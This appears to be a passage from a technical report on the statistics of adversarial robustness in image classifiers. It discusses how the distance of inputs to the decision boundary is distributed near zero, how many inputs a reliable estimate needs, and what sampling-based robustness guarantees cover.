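A geometric argument reaches the same conclusion without mentioning scores. Take two classes, and let ρ₀(x) and ρ₁(x) be the density of inputs from each class at the point x, scaled so that together they add up to 1 over the whole space. The correctly classified inputs within a small l2 distance ε of the boundary form a thin layer on each side. The layer on the side of class 0 holds a share of about ε times ρ₀ integrated over the boundary, and likewise for class 1. For densities that vary continuously,

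added adversarial error ≈ ε × the integral of (ρ₀ + ρ₁) over the boundary.

The slope at zero is therefore the data density integrated over the boundary. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes at distance 2 from a flat boundary, the slope is 0.054, so a budget of 0.1 should add about 0.54 percentage points of error. The exact figure is 0.60. For an l∞ budget, the layer is thicker where the boundary runs diagonally to the pixel axes. This changes the slope, but the added error is still proportional to ε.

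With more classes, the integral covers every piece of boundary. The same argument explains the powers in the order-statistics result. Near a point where three classes meet, two gaps must be small at once, so the share of inputs within ε of such a point is proportional to ε², and the density at distance ε is proportional to ε. The argument assumes that the data are spread smoothly there, but not that the scores are independent.

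Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, write the total error under attack as

clean error + ε × Per_ε,

where Per_ε, which they call a nonlocal perimeter, is the added adversarial error divided by ε. Written this way, training against attacks is equivalent to minimising the clean error plus a penalty on the length of the boundary, where stretches of boundary that run through dense data count for more. They expected Per_ε to approach an ordinary weighted perimeter as the budget shrinks.

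*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2022) proves this in the sense needed to compare optimal classifiers. For continuous densities, the weight is ρ₀ + ρ₁, as in the formula above. The paper also shows that if several classifiers share the lowest possible clean error, adversarial training selects one with the smallest weighted perimeter as the budget shrinks to zero, which here means the smallest density of distances at zero.

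Adversarial training with a small budget ε may not be able to bring the density to zero, however. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds the distance between the best boundary under attack and the boundary with the lowest clean error. The distance is at most a constant times ε if the second boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. An earlier bound was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input dimensions. That bound is useless for images, because this factor is still 0.997 with 784 pixels and ε = 0.1. The paper assumes that data can occur anywhere in the input space and that the classifier can take any shape. If so, a small training budget can't move the boundary out of the region where the classes overlap, and the density at the boundary remains positive.

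### When is the slope zero?

The slope of F(ε) at ε = 0 is zero if no correctly classified inputs lie right next to the boundary. This is clearest when the boundary runs through an empty gap between the classes, because F(ε) is then exactly zero up to the distance of the closest input. The density can also fall gradually to zero towards the boundary, as it does for the Rayleigh and log-normal curves. Bungert and Stinson also give the less useful example of a classifier that gets every input wrong, so an attacker has no correct classifications to change.

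Misclassified clean inputs make it less likely that the density falls to zero at the boundary. If some inputs of a class lie just across the boundary, and the density of that class varies smoothly, then other inputs of the class lie just inside it. The density of correctly classified inputs could reach zero there only if the density of the class dipped to zero exactly at the boundary. Training may create such dips around the training images by pushing the boundary away from them, but it cannot do this directly for test images.

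Image datasets appear to have gaps between their classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels, measuring distance in l∞ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Closest training images from different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
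| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of its classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images, including a duplicated image with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. No classifier can get both copies of an image right when their labels conflict. In every dataset, test images were also at least 0.110 away from training images of other classes.

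Yang and colleagues proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier makes no errors under any attack up to r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. The separation of 0.212 in CIFAR-10 gives r = 0.106, or 27 brightness steps, so such a classifier would have F(ε) = 0 up to that distance on these images.

Yang and colleagues point out that this evidence describes samples rather than the underlying distributions. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it. Their MNIST figure is already lower than the 0.88 that Risse and colleagues reported. Very close pairs may exist but be too rare to appear in a dataset of this size.

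A trained network doesn't necessarily put its boundary in the gap between classes, even when they are separated. Cubuk and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 92.6% clean accuracy, but its added error grew in proportion to ε at budgets below one brightness step, far less than the 27 steps that the separation would allow. Their network for shuffled MNIST labels is an even clearer case because it made no errors on its training images, yet still had an exponent of 1.2 on them.

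One reason is that separated classes can still be hard to tell apart. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class but even further from the other members of its own. A network that learns from a limited sample may then put the boundary on the wrong side of that image or very close to it. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared altered versions of MNIST with the same distance between classes and found different robust accuracies, which in one comparison were 91.3%, 94.6% and 98.6%.

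### Can the three answers be reconciled?

The error rates that Lyu and colleagues measured under weak noise are compatible with a positive density f(0) at the boundary. Noise corrects some errors while causing others, so the net increase in the error rate can be proportional to σ² even when f(0) is well above zero.

Their description of the histogram is also ambiguous. They wrote that the distribution "appears to be linear when it is close to zero", and a straight line doesn't have to pass through the origin. Suppose the density is a + cr. Noise with standard deviation σ then makes a share

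0.399·aσ + cσ²/4

of the correctly classified images wrong. For the least regularised classifier and σ = 0.01, Lyu and colleagues predicted an increase of 0.04 percentage points. Even if c were zero, this would limit the intercept a to about 0.1. The truncated normal with the same mean and standard deviation has an intercept of about 0.9. So unless their unpublished calculation subtracted corrected errors, they must have used a line that passed through or very near the origin.

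The histogram is weak evidence for such a line. Lyu and colleagues read the numbers off a graph, and the steps of their line search left visible gaps between the bars. A coarse first step would also remove the smallest distances. The classifier misclassified about 6% of images, so a positive intercept is more plausible, by the argument about clean errors.

The log-normal fits are harder to reconcile with Cubuk and colleagues' results, because both groups studied fully connected MNIST networks. But the fits use about 100 images per network, too few to test the lower tail. The density could follow a log-normal curve for most images and still level off at a small positive value near zero. This would hardly affect the fit, but it would determine the error rate at the smallest perturbation budgets.

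Each of the three answers could also be right for some networks. A network with no errors and a wide gap between its classes could have almost no images near the boundary, while a less accurate one could have many.

### A test using the slope of F

A plot of log F(ε) against log ε can distinguish the three answers. Its slope is

ε·f(ε)/F(ε),

which is the exponent B that Cubuk and colleagues estimated, except that F counts only inputs that were correct to begin with. As ε shrinks, the slope approaches 1 for any positive density at zero and 2 for a Rayleigh. For a log-normal it keeps growing. At the point where F equals p, the log-normal's slope is φ(z)/(vp), where z is the matching standard normal value, φ is the standard normal density and v is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the distance.

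The next table gives slopes, calculated for this report, at three points of each distribution. The truncated normal and the log-normal match the mean and standard deviation of the least regularised classifier, so v is 0.51.

| Distribution | Slope where F = 10% | Where F = 1% | Where F = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Truncated normal | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Rayleigh | 1.90 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
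| Log-normal | 3.4 | 5.2 | 6.5 |

The exponents of 0.9 to 1.3 from Cubuk and colleagues match the first two rows. Even the 1.3 for PGD doesn't imply that the density falls to zero, because a truncated normal has nearly that slope at its 10% point. A density that starts above zero and rises with distance gives a slope between 1 and 2 until ε is small enough for the slope to approach 1. To distinguish such a density from a Rayleigh, one has to measure the slope at smaller ε and see whether it falls towards 1 or settles at 2.

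Measurement errors can mimic either result. If a distance of zero is recorded for misclassified images, or for images on which a verifier runs out of time, F stops shrinking at small budgets and the slope falls towards 0. If an attack can't record distances below its first step, F drops to zero below that step and the slope looks very steep.

The slope can vary a lot between networks, as the robust accuracies given earlier for two of Bosman and colleagues' MNIST networks show. Between budgets of 0.012 and 0.04, the average slope is about 1.3 for "relu_4_1024". The other network, "net", had no images within 0.012, but even with one image that close, its slope would be above 3. Both networks passed the log-normal test, yet "relu_4_1024" looks more like a truncated normal over this range. However, its slope depends on only a few images at the smaller budget, and the range stops well short of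 the boundary.

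## How many inputs does a reliable estimate near zero need?

About 100 distances can be enough to tell which of two networks has the larger 5% quantile, the distance that 5% of correctly classified inputs fall below. Measuring how F(ε) behaves close to zero takes thousands, because precision depends on how many inputs are in the lower tail. Any bias in the individual distances adds to these sampling errors.

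### Counting inputs below a budget

Suppose none of n randomly chosen inputs has a distance below ε. If the true share of such inputs is F(ε), the chance of this is (1 − F(ε))ⁿ, which drops to 5% when F(ε) is about 3/n. The 95% upper bound on F(ε) is therefore about 3/n. For the MNIST network "net", none of the 99 images had a distance below 0.012, so the true F(0.012) could still be as high as 3%.

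If some inputs fall below ε, the relative standard error of the estimated share is √((1 − F)/(nF)), or roughly one divided by the square root of the number of inputs below ε. Reducing this error to 20% therefore requires about 25 such inputs.

| True share below ε | Inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one | Inputs for a 20% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 475 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,500 |
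| 0.07% | 4,300 | 36,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 250,000 |

The third row matches the size of the rise in error that Lyu and colleagues measured under very weak noise. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets have 10,000 images each, enough to measure a share of about 0.25% this precisely.

A net change is harder to measure than a simple share. If noise makes 0.40% of inputs newly wrong and corrects 0.33%, the net rise is only 0.07%, but all 0.73% of inputs that change contribute random variation. Measuring that rise to within 20% would take about 370,000 inputs with one noisy copy each. Using several noisy copies of each input would reduce the number of inputs needed.

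At the 3.5 processor hours per image that Bosman and colleagues needed, computing 36,000 verified distances would take 14 years of processor time. But estimating the lower tail requires a full search only for images whose distances fall below the largest distance of interest, and one verifier query per image at that distance identifies them. For 10,000 images with 1% in the tail, this would cut the processor time from about four years to four or five months, assuming that each query takes as long as the average one in Bosman and colleagues' searches.

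### The robustness margin

In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues (2025) propose comparing networks by a low quantile of the distance distribution. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate q, such as 5%, and the robustness margin is the distance at which F equals q. Robust accuracy instead requires the user to choose a budget, and gives the failure rate at that budget. Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that engineers are used to setting acceptable failure rates, whereas choosing a budget takes expertise in verification.

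Two methods give a confidence interval for the margin, which is the 5% quantile of the distances. The first uses order statistics (the distances sorted from smallest to largest) and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. The number of sampled distances below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution. With 100 inputs, this number is between 1 and 10 in 98% of samples, and the true quantile then lies between the smallest and the 11th smallest distance.

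A two-sided 95% interval for a quantile allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. If the lower end must be a sampled distance, the lowest choice is the smallest one, which is too high if all n distances lie above the true quantile. For the 5% quantile, the chance of that is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 2.5% at n = 72. With fewer inputs, no sampled distance is a valid lower end for the two-sided interval, but a one-sided 95% lower bound needs only 59. The two-sided minimum is 368 inputs for the 1% quantile and about 37,000 for the 0.01% quantile.

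The published formula still returns an interval for smaller samples, but the interval doesn't have the stated confidence. The probabilities below come from the binomial distribution.

| Inputs | Interval from the published formula | Chance that it contains the true 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Smallest to 3rd smallest | 39% |
| 20 | Smallest to 4th smallest | 63% |
| 50 | Smallest to 7th smallest | 91% |

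With 72 or more inputs, the formula places the lower end of the interval one position too high, which makes the interval slightly too narrow. With 100 inputs, for example, it uses the second smallest distance, which has a 3.7% chance of being above the true quantile.

The second method assumes that the distances follow a log-normal distribution. It takes the logarithms of the distances, computes their mean and standard deviation, and derives an interval for the quantile of the fitted curve. All the inputs contribute to this estimate, including those far from the boundary.

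Kielhöfer and colleagues tested the log-normal method and the order statistics on "net", "net_256x4" and "relu_4_1024", using precomputed distances for about 1,000 images per network. For each sample size from 10 to 850, they drew 1,000 random samples and checked whether the two networks' intervals did not overlap and were in the right order. At the 5% quantile, "net" and "relu_4_1024" were about equally robust, and both were more robust than "net_256x4". The log-normal method needed about 100 inputs to identify the more robust network reliably, and the order statistics needed at least 200.

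Theory predicts nearly the same ratio. If the distances really are log-normal, order statistics need about 1.9 times as many inputs to estimate a 5% quantile equally well. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

When the data were insufficient, both methods usually gave overlapping intervals rather than favoring the wrong network. This is partly because the comparison is strict, since two equal networks with equally wide 95% intervals would have non-overlapping intervals only about 0.6% of the time. The exception was the order-statistic method with fewer than 20 inputs, which often gave non-overlapping intervals for the two equal networks because of the low probabilities in the table.

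Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend adding inputs until the intervals separate. This saves computation, but each extra check adds a chance that the intervals of two equal networks will separate by accident, so it is safer to fix the number of checks in advance. They acknowledge that three networks are a small test. A tie at 5% is little evidence about other quantiles, especially for "net" and "relu_4_1024", whose F curves cross.

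### Why success at 5% does not extend to 0.01%

With 100 inputs, about five have distances below the 5% quantile, so the data can reveal a badly wrong estimate there. The expected number below the 0.01% quantile is only 0.01, so an estimate there depends entirely on the fitted curve.

Suppose the 5% quantile is 0.02. The table shows three ways the distribution could continue from there towards zero, using the shapes from the previous section. In the log-normal case, the logarithm of the distance has a standard deviation of 0.51.

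| Shape below the 5% quantile | Distance at the 0.01% quantile | Share of inputs within 0.007 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant density | 0.00004 | 1.75% |
| Density proportional to distance | 0.0009 | 0.61% |
| Log-normal | 0.007 | 0.01% |

All three distributions have the same 5% quantile, but their 0.01% quantiles differ by a factor of more than 150. A sample of 100 inputs would contain on average 1.75, 0.61 or 0.01 inputs within a distance of 0.007, depending on the distribution, so finding none would be consistent with any of the three.

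The log-normal method's confidence interval does not account for this problem, because it allows for errors in the fitted mean and standard deviation but not in the shape of the distribution. For 100 inputs, the interval at the 0.01% quantile would run from roughly 0.005 to 0.009. The method also appears to save more inputs the further it extrapolates. At the 0.01% quantile, order statistics would need about 80 times as many inputs for the same precision, but this saving comes from assuming that the log-normal curve holds where there are no data.

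A method for estimating rare errors around a single image has the same weakness. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, add random perturbations to an image, record the network's highest confidence in any wrong class, and fit a normal curve to these scores. The curve's upper tail gives the probability of a confident error. Fewer than 13% of CIFAR-10 test images had normally distributed scores, so for the others they first apply a transformation that often makes the scores normal, then check the result with a test that is sensitive to the tails. In one example with 10,000 perturbations, the fitted curve gave an error probability of 0.02%. That is about two of the 10,000 perturbations, too few to check the curve at that point.

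### Estimating the exponent

The alternative to fitting the whole distribution is to use only the smallest distances. Suppose that F(ε) is proportional to ε^B below some cut-off ε₀, where B is 1 for a constant density and 2 for one proportional to distance. If m of the measured distances r lie below ε₀, the estimate of B is

m / (the sum of ln(ε₀/r) over those m distances).

The formula works because, under the power law, ln(ε₀/r) averages 1/B. *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues, 2015) derives the formula as the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of B that makes the observed distances most probable. The paper applies it to distances between data points, but the mathematics is the same for distances to a decision boundary. The formula estimates xf(x)/F(x) as x approaches zero, which is the slope used to compare the three shapes in the previous section.

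For example, take a cut-off of 0.01 and distances of 0.002, 0.004, 0.006, 0.008 and 0.009. The logarithms are 1.61, 0.92, 0.51, 0.22 and 0.11, which add up to 3.37, so the estimate is 5/3.37 = 1.49. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 3.0, which includes both 1 and 2. With so few distances, the estimate also tends to be too high, by 25% on average for m = 5. *Linear Regression for Power Law Distribution Fitting* (2023) corrects for this by multiplying by (m − 1)/m, which lowers this estimate to 1.19.

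The relative standard error is about 1/√m. The next table also shows how often the best rule for choosing between exponents 1 and 2 would pick the wrong one, as calculated for this report.

| Distances below the cut-off | Relative standard error | Wrong choice between 1 and 2 | Inputs needed if 1% lie below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 23% | 500 |
| 20 | 22% | 6% | 2,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.03% | 10,000 |

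Five distances can't separate the two exponents, but a hundred can, provided that the power law holds all the way up to the cut-off.

### Choosing the cut-off

A high cut-off includes distances that don't follow the power law, and a low one leaves too few distances for a reliable estimate. Suppose the density at distance r is 0.2 + 20r. This density is positive at the boundary, so the true exponent at zero is 1, but the density rises steeply as r increases.

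| Cut-off | Share of inputs below it | Average estimate in large samples | Inputs needed for 100 distances below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 1.71 | 830 |
| 0.03 | 1.5% | 1.43 | 6,700 |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 1.20 | 33,000 |
| 0.003 | 0.069% | 1.07 | 145,000 |

With 830 inputs and a cut-off of 0.1, the estimate would be about 1.7 with a standard error of 0.17. A researcher could easily take that for an exponent of 2 and wrongly conclude that the density falls to zero.

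The statistical literature on power laws mostly concerns very large values, such as the sizes of solar flares, but the same mathematics applies to the reciprocals of small distances. *Parameter estimation for power-law distributions by maximum likelihood methods* (2007) varies the cut-off and looks for a plateau, a range over which the estimate stays the same. In the table the estimate keeps falling, which suggests that the cut-off is still too high. A short plateau can arise by chance, because estimates at neighbouring cut-offs share most of their data.

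*The Effect of Limited Sample Sizes* (2016) recommends choosing the cut-off that gives the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap between the data and the fitted power law. This is less subjective than judging a plot by eye, but it can reject a cut-off only if the sample is large enough to show the misfit. Even the curves for exponents 1 and 2 differ by at most 0.25 below the cut-off.

Another technique is bagging, which averages the estimates from many random subsamples. *On the Use of Bagging for Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation* (2026) reports that bagging generally reduced the total error of this type of estimate on benchmark data, mainly by making the estimates less variable. Bagging can't provide information about distances smaller than the smallest one in the sample.

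The verifier's grid can also bias the exponent. With the 0.002 steps that Bosman and colleagues used and a cut-off of 0.011, rounding distances down to the grid would turn a true exponent of 2 into an estimate of about 1.5, even after excluding images below the first grid point. Fitting the number of inputs in each interval, instead of treating the recorded values as exact, corrects this.

*Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) gives the standard error for such a fit when each interval is a fixed multiple of the one before. If the radii double at each step, the standard error is 8% larger than with exact distances when the exponent is 2, and 2% larger when it is 1. A grid such as 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.008 would therefore suit the lower tail, and extending it closer to zero would take few extra queries.

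With at least 100 distances below the cut-off, one can cautiously extend the power law to smaller distances. If 1% of inputs lie below ε₀ and the exponent is 1.0 ± 0.1, about 0.01% lie below ε₀/100, and the uncertainty in the exponent makes this estimate uncertain by a factor of 1.6. The estimate also assumes that the exponent doesn't change below the smallest measured distances.

### One network or a training method?

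Testing more inputs gives a better estimate for one trained network, but not necessarily for the training method. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed and stopped each at about 99.4% accuracy. They tried to verify 100 test images on each network. At an l∞ budget of 0.007, they proved 54% of the images safe on average, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across networks.

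Sampling 100 images accounts for a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so most of the variation must come from the networks. When Le and Cao split the images in half, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.96. The verifier had only five minutes per image, so some of the variation may reflect how hard each network was to verify. Even so, a claim about a training method needs several trained networks as well as many inputs.

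### What multi-level splitting estimates

Adaptive multi-level splitting can estimate probabilities far too small for ordinary sampling, but these probabilities are not values of F(ε). *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses it to estimate the probability of an error when inputs are drawn from a chosen distribution, usually uniform over all perturbations within some l∞ radius of one image.

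The method tracks the highest wrong class score minus the correct class score, which reaches zero at an error. It works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations and keep the 10% with the highest values. The lowest value among them becomes the first level.
2. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level.
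3. Keep the top 10% again, set a higher level, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

Each full round multiplies the probability by 0.1. If 30% of the final perturbations are errors after six full rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million. If there are no errors, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop and report zero once the estimate falls below a chosen threshold.

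One test used a small collision-detection network with 500 properties, 172 of which had known violations. Splitting found all 172, while ordinary sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight of the rarest. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for ordinary sampling.

As with Gaussian noise, a tiny error probability doesn't rule out a nearby adversarial example. Webb and colleagues warn that their method may be unsuitable against an effective adversary, because the distance to the closest error can then matter more than the error probability. The share of images with a reported probability of zero is therefore an upper bound on the share that is robust.

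Splitting also doesn't reduce the number of images needed to describe a whole dataset. Webb and colleagues used 50 test images in one experiment. Even if none of them had errors within the radius, up to 6% of other images could. Applying splitting to the distribution of natural images would require a mathematical model of that distribution.

*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) proposes a statistical test of robustness to random perturbations across a whole dataset. The counting rules above apply directly to independently drawn pairs of an input and a perturbation. If 3,000 pairs produce no errors, the rules bound the overall error rate at 0.1%. This rate averages over perturbations, so it also gives little information about the worst perturbation.

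### What a sampling guarantee covers

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee about distances for inputs on which the network's confidence is at least some level. If no such input in the sample has a distance below ρ, then only a small share of all such inputs do. With high probability, this holds for every combination of confidence and distance at once, so users can choose both after seeing the data. The required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels.

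In the main setting, Blohm and colleagues sampled 989,534 images and allowed a 1% chance that the guarantee fails. If the guarantee holds, at most 1% of confident inputs have a distance below ρ, for any confidence level that at least 1% of inputs reach. A looser setting needed 31,635 images and limits the share to 5%. If the user fixed one confidence level and one distance in advance, simple counting would need only about 46,000 images to reach the 1% limit. The main setting needs more because its guarantee covers all combinations of confidence level and distance at once.

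The guarantee's scope depends on how the distances were computed. The larger samples used PGD, so their guarantee limits only how often PGD finds a nearby adversarial example, and PGD can miss ones that exist. The smaller samples used an incomplete verifier, whose proven radii support a claim about the true distances.

The images must also be independent draws from the distribution of interest, so many noisy copies of one image can't replace new images. Blohm and colleagues didn't have a million separate images and instead added Gaussian noise to images from validation sets of about 12,000 for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

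Blohm and colleagues prove how the guarantee weakens when the sampled distribution differs from the real one. If the probability of any event can differ by up to 0.1 percentage points between the two, the 1% limit in the main setting rises to about 12%. The results on 10,000 real test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 of 230 trials. The other 19 trials failed, compared with the two or three expected at a 1% failure rate. Blohm and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the noisy validation images and the real distribution could explain many of these failures.
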